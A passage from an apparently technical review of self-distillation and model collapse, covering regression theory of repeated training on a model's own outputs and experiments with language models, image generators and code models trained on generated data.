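The explanation closest to the kernel theory comes from Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On Student-Teacher Deviations in Distillation*. They found that students systematically exaggerate their teachers' confidence, and they connect this to gradient descent's bias towards learning strong data directions before weak ones. They show that, in some simple settings, distillation exaggerates this bias, which can improve accuracy while making the student deviate from its teacher.

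A linear model with two directions shows how this can happen without any penalty. Suppose the teacher stops training when it has learned 90 per cent of the labels' component along the strong direction and 23 per cent along the weak one. A student trained on the teacher's predictions for the same time learns the same shares of what the teacher kept, which leaves it with 81 per cent of the original strong component and 5 per cent of the weak one. The ratio of the strong share to the weak share is about four for the teacher and about sixteen for the student.

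This mechanism does not require the network to reach a minimum, so it fits the evidence on imperfect copying better than the kernel theory does. Like the kernel theory, it explains a gain only when the strong directions contain the signal. It also predicts that stopping the teacher's training at a better time could give some of the same gain, so a comparison needs a teacher whose training time was chosen well.

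#### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely increase the loss. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) report that students end up in flatter minima than their teachers, and propose that this is why self-distillation helps. They also found that students surpassed even highly accurate teachers, and give examples that contradict some earlier explanations.

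The gains over accurate teachers suggest that distillation does not only help poor ones. However, an accurate network may not have the best weight decay or training time. On fixed features, Das and Sanghavi's CIFAR-100 teacher reached 69.4 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of its labels wrong, not far below the 72.8 per cent it reached with correct labels. A stronger penalty was still enough for it to match its student.

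Flatness may also be a by-product of regularisation rather than the cause of better predictions. It is also hard to measure. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every prediction unchanged but alters some common measures of flatness. A stronger test would train the teacher with a method that optimises for flat minima directly. If flatness causes the gain, a student distilled from that teacher should improve on it only slightly.

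## Rounds that train on random samples from the model

When a student trains on random samples from its teacher, as generative models usually do, each round filters out old noise but also adds new noise to the targets.

In regression, we can imitate this by adding a random error to each prediction before the student trains on it. People train generative models to reproduce the scatter in real data as well as the average, so the natural choice is an error with the same variance σ² as the original label noise. Along a direction with shrinkage factor h, the variance after round t is then

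σ² × (h² + h⁴ + … + h²ᵗ⁺²).

With exact predictions, only the last term remains, because no new noise replaces the noise that earlier rounds removed. The next table shows the total error in the two-direction example when the signal is in the strong direction and σ² = 1.

| Targets | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact predictions | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.62 | 10 |
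| Predictions plus new noise | 1.16 | 2.14 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 14.6 |

Both rows have the same squared bias, but the new noise makes round 1 nearly double the error instead of slightly reducing it. Even much less noise would cancel the gain, which disappears once the variance of the added error exceeds about 0.076. A purely distilled student would have to train on the average of at least 14 samples per input to beat its teacher.

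### How repeated sampling loses rare outputs

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare outputs. In late collapse, its outputs barely resemble the original data and are often much less varied.

Suppose a teacher produces a certain word once in every 1,000 words on average, and its student trains on 1,000 words sampled from it. The word has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample. If it is missing, a student that copies the frequencies in its training data gives the word a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeating this process eventually leaves only one output, even though each student fits its data perfectly. A student that trained on the teacher's exact probabilities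 would keep the word.

Something similar happens when each round fits a normal distribution to M samples by estimating their mean and variance, then draws M samples from it for the next round. The variance tends to zero even though each estimate is unbiased. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. With 100 samples per round, we calculate that the variance in a typical run halves about every 70 rounds.

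Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. A few unusual runs cause this growth, because their variance grows and their mean drifts far away. In a typical run, the mean converges as the variance vanishes.

These theorems describe the limit of infinitely many rounds, and large samples make the process much slower. With a million samples per round, the variance would take about 10,000 rounds to fall by 1 per cent. Rare outputs are more likely to be lost, because whether they persist depends on how often they appear in the sample.

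### Experiments with language models and image generators

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had already trained on general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the fine-tuned model write continuations of passages from the same collection, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several rounds, which this literature calls generations.

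Perplexity on real text, where lower is better, was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training only on generated text meant "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That wording is ambiguous, but even a rise of 28 points would leave perplexity at 62, far better than before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models trained for twice as many passes through the data.

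The generated text got much worse. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Many outputs repeated phrases, but repetition did not fully explain the decline, since penalising it roughly doubled the perplexity.

Sampling noise is probably not the main cause either, because the models generated text with beam search instead of random sampling. The search kept the five most probable partial continuations at each step, which avoids rare wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on a model's most probable outputs than on random samples.

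Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared random sampling with sampling that favours typical images. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. Every generation started from scratch. The results depended on the real data available to later generations:

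- **No real images:** Both quality and variety fell with random sampling, and the digits were illegible by generation 10. When the samples favoured typical images, quality held up but variety fell faster.
- **The original real images:** The same decline occurred, but more slowly.
- **New real images every generation:** With enough of them, the error settled at a level that did not depend on the first model.

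Favouring typical images is common in practice, because people prefer the outputs that look best.

Generated data can also help when new real data keep arriving. In simulations with normal distributions, Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding random samples from the previous model always reduced the long-run error, compared with using only the latest real data. The samples contain some information from earlier real data that the new model is not trained on. When the samples were biased towards typical values, adding them helped only up to a limited number.

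### Replacing old data or adding to it

Linear regression shows how quickly the errors build up. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, study a chain in which each model labels new inputs, random noise enters the labels, and the next model trains on those labels alone. With p features, n examples per round, more examples than features and no penalty, the excess risk after round t is

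(t + 1) × σ²p/(n − p − 1).

Each round adds as much error as the first fit had. For example, with 100 features, about 1,100 examples and σ² = 1, the error rises by 0.1 per round. Eventually the model does worse than one that always predicts zero.

A large final training set helps the last student copy its teacher more accurately, but it doesn't remove the teacher's errors. A stronger penalty can limit the damage, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that it has to be chosen to account for the generated labels. With the penalty that would be best for real labels, the error can increase as the training set grows.

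Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that these chains discard all earlier data, whereas generated text and images on the internet add to what is already there. In their version, each round adds n generated labels to the existing data, and the next model trains on all of it.

The first round of generated labels makes up half of the data, the next round a third, and so on. Fitting the old data again just reproduces the previous model, so only the noise in the newest labels changes the fit. In round t, that noise has a weight of 1/(t + 1), and its contribution to the squared error has a weight of 1/(t + 1)². The total error is therefore the first model's error multiplied by

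1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(t + 1)²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The next table compares the two approaches with a third, in which each round discards the old data but generates a larger set, with 2n labels in round 1, 3n in round 2, and so on. The table gives all errors as multiples of the first model's error.

| Training data | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 9 | Round 99 | Endless rounds |
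|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced, same size | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Replaced, growing size | 1 | 1.5 | 2.28 | 2.93 | 5.19 | no limit |
| Added to the old data | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Keeping the old data limits the harm but doesn't remove it, since every round still makes the model slightly worse.

In this regression model, whether training only on generated data leads to collapse depends on how fast the datasets grow. If round t generates (t + 1)² times as many labels as the original data contained, the error stays below the same limit of 1.64, even with no real data after round 0. But round 99 would then need 10,000 times as many labels as the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), by contrast, describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data. *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*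 (2026), cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), gives a criterion for repeated fits of a normal distribution.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested their idea on generative models. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from language models. The test loss rose for every model size and sampling method when they replaced the old stories with generated ones, but it stayed the same or fell when they kept the old stories and added the generated ones.

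The models that kept the old data also trained for more steps, because their datasets were larger. To check whether this mattered, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained other models on equally large datasets of only generated stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which matches the middle row of the table.

In a diffusion model for molecule shapes, the loss also stayed roughly constant over eight generations when old data was kept. A face generator's error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from its images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly on a much smaller dataset, even though old data was kept, and they don't know why the results differ.

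### What counts as collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in regression as error that grows without limit, so a chain whose error levels off at 1.64 times its starting value avoids collapse. The same chain fails the stricter standard of Alemohammad and colleagues, who say that a chain has "Model Autophagy Disorder", or goes MAD, if the expected distance from the real data grows over the generations, even if that distance eventually levels off.

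The definitions partly explain why the two groups reached different conclusions about keeping old data. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all of the original face photographs and added samples from every earlier generation, much like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but quality and variety still fell. Both groups found that image generators declined more slowly when the old data was kept. But the definitions don't explain why the language models trained on TinyStories did not decline at all.

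*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) uses linear regression to show that the same chain of models can collapse under one published definition and not under another. When new labels replace old ones, the error grows without limit, but the outputs keep some variety. Solution collapse in self-distillation is the opposite, since all variety disappears but the error stays finite.

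In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), Alemohammad and co-workers later distinguished mitigation, which keeps the error bounded, from prevention, which keeps later models at least as good as the first. They wrote that no method had yet achieved prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge, such as an independent check on the samples. Keeping old data in the regression model achieves only mitigation.

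The definition of model collapse was still not settled in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* counts as collapse any decline in performance that occurs as more generated data enters training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) requires the ratio of two errors to grow without limit. The second paper studies several linear models that train on one another's outputs. It proves that, if no model starts out much worse than the others, whether a model collapses depends only on its place in the network.

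### The best share of real data

In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025) work out how much weight to give new real labels that arrive every round, for linear regression with more features than examples. In their main set-up, the inputs stay the same, and each round brings new real labels and new noisy labels from the previous model. The targets are a weighted average of the two, with a fixed weight w on the real labels and 1 − w on the generated ones, so w corresponds to 1 − ξ.

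Without a penalty, the mixing weight affects only the variance. Let V be the variance in the long run, measured in multiples of the variance from a single set of real labels. The generated labels contain the previous model's noise, V, plus new noise of size 1, so

V = w² + (1 − w)² × (V + 1).

Solving for V gives [w² + (1 − w)²] / [w(2 − w)]. V is lowest at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where V is also 0.618. At this w, using the generated labels makes the variance 38 per cent lower than training each model on only the newest real labels. The generated labels lower the variance at any w between 1/3 and 1, but at w = 0 the variance grows without limit.

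*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He et al., 2025) had already found the same weight for problems with few features. Garg and colleagues show that it applies for a wide range of feature variances and correlations. When they let the weight change each round, the best value falls from 2/3 in round 1 towards 0.618, and the long-run error is the same as with a fixed weight.

The golden ratio depends on the sampling noise. If each round used the previous model's exact predictions instead of samples, the equation would lose its "+ 1", and V would become w/(2 − w), which approaches zero as w does. With a weight of 1/(t + 1) in round t, the model would exactly match a fit to the average of all real labels so far, so exact predictions would be a much better substitute for the old labels than noisy samples are.

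Keeping all the real labels would therefore be much better than mixing the newest ones with samples. Garg and colleagues explain that this may not be possible, because storage limits or privacy rules can force people to delete old labels, or the labels may go out of date.

With a ridge penalty, the best weight on the real labels is at least one half in the cases that Garg and colleagues solve. It rises with the signal-to-noise ratio and approaches 1 for very large penalties. They also examine a version in which the inputs change and only some get real labels. Collapse is unavoidable in this version for certain ratios of features to examples.

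Diffusion models have sources of error besides sampling noise. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a fixed share of each generation's training data is new and real, but truncation error, which comes from cutting the diffusion process short, is still enough to make the models drift away from the real distribution.

According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier work shows that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set. The paper then examines another possible harm, in which labels generated over several rounds cause a selection procedure to discard useful features before the final model is fitted.

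### Whether a small share of generated data still does harm

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proves that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the share of generated data shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites this result as showing that as little as 0.1 per cent generated data can stop a model from improving.

Here, collapse means that the error stops falling as the dataset grows. This can happen, for example, when a share q of the examples has labels from a wrong linear model and the rest have correct labels, with the same kinds of inputs in both groups. With no penalty and far more examples than features, the fitted coefficients approach a weighted average of the wrong and correct coefficients, with weight q on the wrong ones, so the error levels off at q² times the wrong model's error.

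With q = 0.001, progress stops when the error is a millionth of the wrong model's error, and with q = 0.5, it stops at a quarter. The result is therefore a serious warning about large shares of generated data, but in this simple case it is a much weaker warning about tiny ones.

The strong-collapse analysis also assumes that the source of generated labels doesn't improve as the dataset grows. Garg and colleagues point out that its generated data do not come from a model fitted to the real data. In the chain that Gerstgrasser and colleagues study, the generated data do come from such a model, so larger datasets make the generating models more accurate. The error after any number of rounds still tends to zero as n grows, even when nearly all of the labels are generated.

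According to *Strong Model Collapse*, generated data can harm larger models more than smaller ones, but this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

### Why these results don't contradict the gains from self-distillation

Dohmatob and colleagues warn against confusing model collapse with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the person training the model has the original labels and can use them to tune each round, whereas in the paper's collapse setting, the final model has to be trained on whatever labels the chain produced.

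The one-round theory for ridge regression lets us separate the effect of tuning from the effect of sampling. The student's error with exact predictions is R + ξλR′ + ξ²D, where R is the teacher's error, R′ is its slope and D measures how much retraining changes the predictions. If the targets use a noisy sample of each prediction instead, the error rises by ξ²N, where N is σ² times the sum of h² over all directions. The best mixing weight becomes

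ξ* = −λR′ / [2(D + N)],

and the gain over the teacher becomes λ²R′² / [4(D + N)]. This holds for error at the training inputs, averaged over the noise.

Sampling therefore does not change the sign of the best weight or rule out a gain, but it can make the gain very small. In the two-direction example, N is 1.06, while D is only 0.15 when the signal is in the strong direction. The next table shows the effect.

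| Where the signal is | Teacher's error | Best ξ, exact | Error | Best ξ, sampled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.16 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Weak direction | 3.56 | −1.5 | 1.99 | −0.59 | 2.94 |

When the signal is in the strong direction, sampled targets help only if ξ is between 0 and 0.19. An equal mix of given and sampled labels raises the error to 1.35, so mixing in the original labels does not guarantee a gain if the weight is fixed in advance. With the model's exact predictions in place of samples, the same equal mix lowers the error to 1.08.

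Garg and colleagues prove that, in regression without a penalty, the best weight on generated labels is zero if no new real labels arrive after round 0. In that setting, refitting the model to its exact predictions on the same inputs changes nothing, so sampling can only add noise. With a penalty, a small weight on the samples can still help because each fit also shrinks the existing noise.

Dang and colleagues point out that, in their theory, strong model collapse does not affect the best student, which never does worse than its teacher. But choosing the best weight requires knowing which labels are real, and people who collect training data from the internet often can't tell.

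Removing the sampling noise does not make every chain safe, since too many rounds of exact predictions can still shrink the model too much.

Negative weights may also help generative models. In *Neon* (2026), cited in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026), Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk report that "negative extrapolation" from self-training improves image generation. They move the model away from its own samples, much like using a negative ξ in ridge regression.

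## Experiments with language models trained on their own outputs

Language models can improve by training on their own outputs, but training on unaltered samples alone gives no systematic gain. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the experiments below, the student usually starts as a copy of its teacher rather than being trained from scratch.

### Why unaltered samples bring no average gain

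Training on a text y moves the model's weights in the direction that raises log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. This direction is the gradient, ∇ log p(y). If the model wrote the texts itself, each y turns up with probability p(y), so the average gradient is

Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all texts always add up to 1.

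Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Training on a "yes" raises the score for "yes" by an amount proportional to 0.2, and training on a "no" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8. In 100 samples from the model, about 80 small increases cancel about 20 large decreases.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that the unchanged model is the best possible solution to this training problem, just as it is when ridge regression without a penalty is repeated on the same inputs.

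Training on a finite set of samples still changes the model at random, and these changes can build up into model collapse, but they don't favour right answers over wrong ones. A systematic gain requires changing the samples, the information the teacher receives, or the training objective.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SPECTRUM* that the calculation can fail if the loss is averaged over the tokens of each text, as is common. Dividing each text's gradient by its length L makes the average gradient equal to the gradient of the expected value of 1/L, so training favours shorter texts.

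Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the calculation on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its answers. Unlike the calculation, the standard version of the experiment trained on every answer twice and truncated the sampling, drawing each token only from the most probable ones that together had 95 per cent of the probability.

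The experiments measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one.

| Training on each answer | Sampling | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | Truncated | 80% |
| Twice | Exact | 86% |
| Once | Truncated | 94% |
| Once | Exact | 100% |

The last row matches the calculation, though it comes from a single run. Training twice on the same samples matters because the average gradient is zero only at the weights that produced them. The first pass moves the student away from those weights and towards the sampled answers, and the second pass moves it further.

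The standard version made the model more confident without making it more accurate. Accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions went from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

### Changing how the model samples

Other changes to the samples can raise accuracy. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the models on those solutions without checking whether they were correct, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs.

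For most models, the experiments raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, and limited sampling to the most probable tokens. The experiment with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, for example, used a temperature of 1.6 and kept at most the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

The next table gives the results on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts does.

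| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, as when a variable name has to match an earlier one. At a "fork", several tokens would work, as when a function could begin with a loop or a recursive call.

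Truncation affects locks and forks differently. Suppose it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80 per cent. At a lock where the right token has a probability of 85 per cent, only that token remains, so the student learns to choose it every time. At a fork where three tokens have probabilities of 35, 30 and 20 per cent, all three remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to 41, 35 and 24 per cent. A high temperature then makes these three probabilities more equal.

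Sampling from the original model at a lower temperature would sharpen both locks and forks. When Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent.

The procedure suppresses weakly supported options and keeps well-supported ones, which is the closest counterpart to the regularisation in ridge regression. This helps if the weak options are mostly mistakes. The samples contain no new information about which programs are correct. The researchers searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have slightly inflated the results, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score also rose from 45.8 to 54.3 per cent on an earlier set of 374 problems.

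A stress test raised the sampling temperature to 2 and switched truncation off. About 62 per cent of the samples contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Training on the samples still raised pass@1 to 48.1 per cent, so the gain can't depend mainly on imitating good programs.

The stress test is also a problem for their theory. Without truncation during training, a student that fits its samples perfectly should behave like the original model at twice the temperature, so training would be unnecessary. But no temperature they tried on the original model came close to 48.1 per cent. Either the best temperature was outside their range, or training did something the theory leaves out. Repetition is one candidate, because the main training run for Qwen3-30B-Instruct was long enough to use every solution about eight times.

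The smaller models lost some other abilities. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent on shell-scripting problems. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent because the model often wrote code instead of a final answer. The two 30B models changed little outside programming.

### Five rounds of training on code

Long and colleagues repeated this kind of training for five rounds with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks and trained once on all of them, right or wrong. They compared mild sampling (temperature 0.8, light truncation) with settings based on those of Zhang and colleagues (temperature 1.5, heavier truncation).

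The next table gives pass@1 on 500 other tasks, and the average number of structurally different correct programs among 16 attempts at a task.

| Sampling and measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, pass@1 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Mild, different correct programs | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.37 | 3.19 | 3.09 |
| Hot, pass@1 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
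| Hot, different correct programs | 3.99 | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.72 | 3.75 | 3.71 |

With mild sampling, the model succeeded more often but in fewer ways. In a separate test with 64 attempts per task, the number of tasks it solved at least once fell from 360 to 352. A sharper output distribution would be expected to have this effect, because it makes likely answers more likely and loses some rare answers that were the only correct ones.

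Temperatures multiply over rounds. If every student fitted its samples perfectly and there were no truncation, five rounds at 0.8 would be equivalent to lowering the original model's temperature to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Real students change less than that, but the original model at a lower temperature is still the natural baseline, just as a stronger penalty is for ridge regression. Long and colleagues tested every model at 0.8, so their comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain a lower temperature would have produced without training.

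The gain also did not carry over to other tasks. Pass@1 hardly changed on two other programming benchmarks, and on one of them, pass@16 fell from 41.5 to 35.5 per cent.

The high-temperature settings may have failed here because temperatures multiply across rounds. Ignoring truncation, five rounds at 1.5 would raise the temperature to about 7.6. But these settings brought no gain even in round 1, unlike in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who tuned the sampling for each model during both training and testing.

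To preserve variety, Long and colleagues propose damping some of the model's internal signals while it generates the training programs. They use 50 reference solutions to decide which signals to damp. After five rounds, this version kept 90 per cent of the original variety in the 64-attempt test, compared with 66 per cent with mild sampling. Its pass@1 was 40.3 per cent. The reference solutions are outside information, although the student never trains on them directly.

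Neither chain shows the rise and fall in accuracy that Mobahi and colleagues found in image classifiers. Accuracy rose every round with mild sampling and never exceeded its starting value with hot sampling. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, accuracy stayed almost flat. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a rise and fall over repeated self-training, but in a measure of the text's structure rather than accuracy. Five rounds may be too few to see a later decline, and Long and colleagues ran each chain only once.

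### Giving the teacher a demonstration

A language model can also be its own teacher if the teacher's prompt contains extra information. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use demonstrations, which are example answers from an expert. Their method works as follows:

1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the same question together with a demonstration.
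3. For every token in the student's answer, the teacher computes the probabilities that it would have given to the possible next tokens.
4. The student's weights change to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The demonstration changes the teacher's probabilities, so the average gradient is no longer zero. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one.

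The demonstrations bring in new information, most clearly in a test on natural disasters that happened after the model's original training. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs raised strict accuracy to 80 per cent, and self-distillation raised it to 89 per cent. On questions that needed the new facts but did not ask for them directly, fine-tuning scored 80 per cent and self-distillation scored 98 per cent.

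Self-distillation also limited forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on something new. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation it held up. They attribute this to the student training on its own answers and to the teacher's probabilities staying fairly close to the original model's. This is a form of regularisation because it limits how far the new data can move the model.

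The method needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. Training also took about four times as long. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids generating new answers by applying the teacher's probabilities to the demonstration's text.

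Training on the student's own answers does not always prevent forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026) cites work by Wang and co-workers in which forgetting increased during this kind of training.

### When self-distillation damages reasoning

A teacher that receives the solution can also teach a style of answer that fails when the solution is unavailable. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected two sets of 800 correct answers to mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The model produced one set without help and the other with a full solution in its prompt. The researchers then trained the original model on each set and measured its accuracy on four collections of problems.

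| Training data | Typical answer length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 12,000 tokens | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution | 2,000 tokens | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every answer in both sets was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the loss of expressions of doubt. In a related comparison, answers written without the solution contained about 180 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", while those written with it contained about 9. These words often come just before the model checks a step or tries another approach. A model that already has the solution doesn't need to check steps or try other approaches, but the student trained on its answers does.

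To test this explanation, they penalised ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Accuracy fell again, though by less. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the penalty also made the answers shorter, and the model may need the extra working more than the expressions of doubt.

Further experiments also taught the student token by token, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. A teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's did more damage than a fixed teacher. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then made the student more confident still, much as in repeated rounds of self-distillation.

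The harm depends on the task. Earlier work had found that this method shortened answers and raised accuracy on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressing doubt is useful on new problems but mostly unnecessary on familiar ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, it quickly did well on those problems with much shorter answers, but its accuracy on other problems fell.

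Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to raise the accuracy of a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5. Self-distillation made the model's answers only 9 per cent shorter. The demonstrations they gave the teacher contained no long chains of reasoning, so it still had to work out most steps itself. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that self-distillation did less damage when they removed the reasoning from the solutions they gave the teacher.

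### When the demonstrations are the model's own answers

Some methods use the student's own correct answers as demonstrations. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that this can sharpen the output distribution even among equally correct answers.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the model gives A twice as often as B. Suppose also that putting a solution in the teacher's prompt multiplies the odds of that solution by 8. The teacher receives A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. The best student averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities, so its odds in favour of A are

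2 × 8^(2/3) × 8^(−1/3) = 4.

The share of A among the correct answers rises from 67 to 80 per cent. If the student then becomes the teacher and the factor stays at 8, the share rises to about 93 per cent in the next round. Reinforcement learning that gives both solutions the same reward would, in theory, leave the odds of A at 2 to 1.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The self-distilled model had good pass@1, but extra attempts rarely solved new problems. It also used the smallest range of routes and failed completely on a test that removed some of the easy ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, quotes a similar result for Qwen3-8B, where self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5.

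The review also warns against using token entropy to measure variety, because a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained by reinforcement learning, but its extra attempts solved fewer new problems.

Self-distillation can preserve the variety of a model's answers when the teacher has demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the gains from this approach persisted with up to 128 attempts per question. The demonstrations came from outside the model, which may be why they did not reinforce its most common answers in the same way.

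### Keeping only outputs that pass a check

Many self-improvement methods generate several answers and train only on the good ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes STaR, a 2022 method that keeps a model's chain of reasoning only if it leads to the correct final answer. Unlike plain self-distillation, STaR relies on correct answers from outside the model.

The calculation at the start of this section shows what the check adds. Let v(y) be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training only on answers that pass gives an average gradient proportional to

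Σ p(y) × v(y) × ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) × v(y).

The sum on the right is the probability that the model passes the check, so the average gradient directly raises the pass rate. Without the check, the average gradient is zero. A judge works the same way, except that the gradient raises the judge's approval rate, which includes any wrong answers the judge accepts.

Checking a model's answers before retraining can only select from those the model already produces. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares training a model on its own answers that agree with its majority vote, on its own answers that match the true solution, and on answers from an external teacher, using the same amount of data for each. On problem sets where the original model rarely succeeded, models trained with either kind of self-training solved between 0 and 2 previously unsolved problems per run, while those trained on the teacher's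 answers solved between 8 and 11.

A majority vote over a model's own answers adds no outside information. If the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, training on the majority answer pushes that share towards 100 per cent. If it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the same training reinforces the wrong answer. The procedure sharpens the model's distribution over answers, which can raise average accuracy when the most common answer is usually right.

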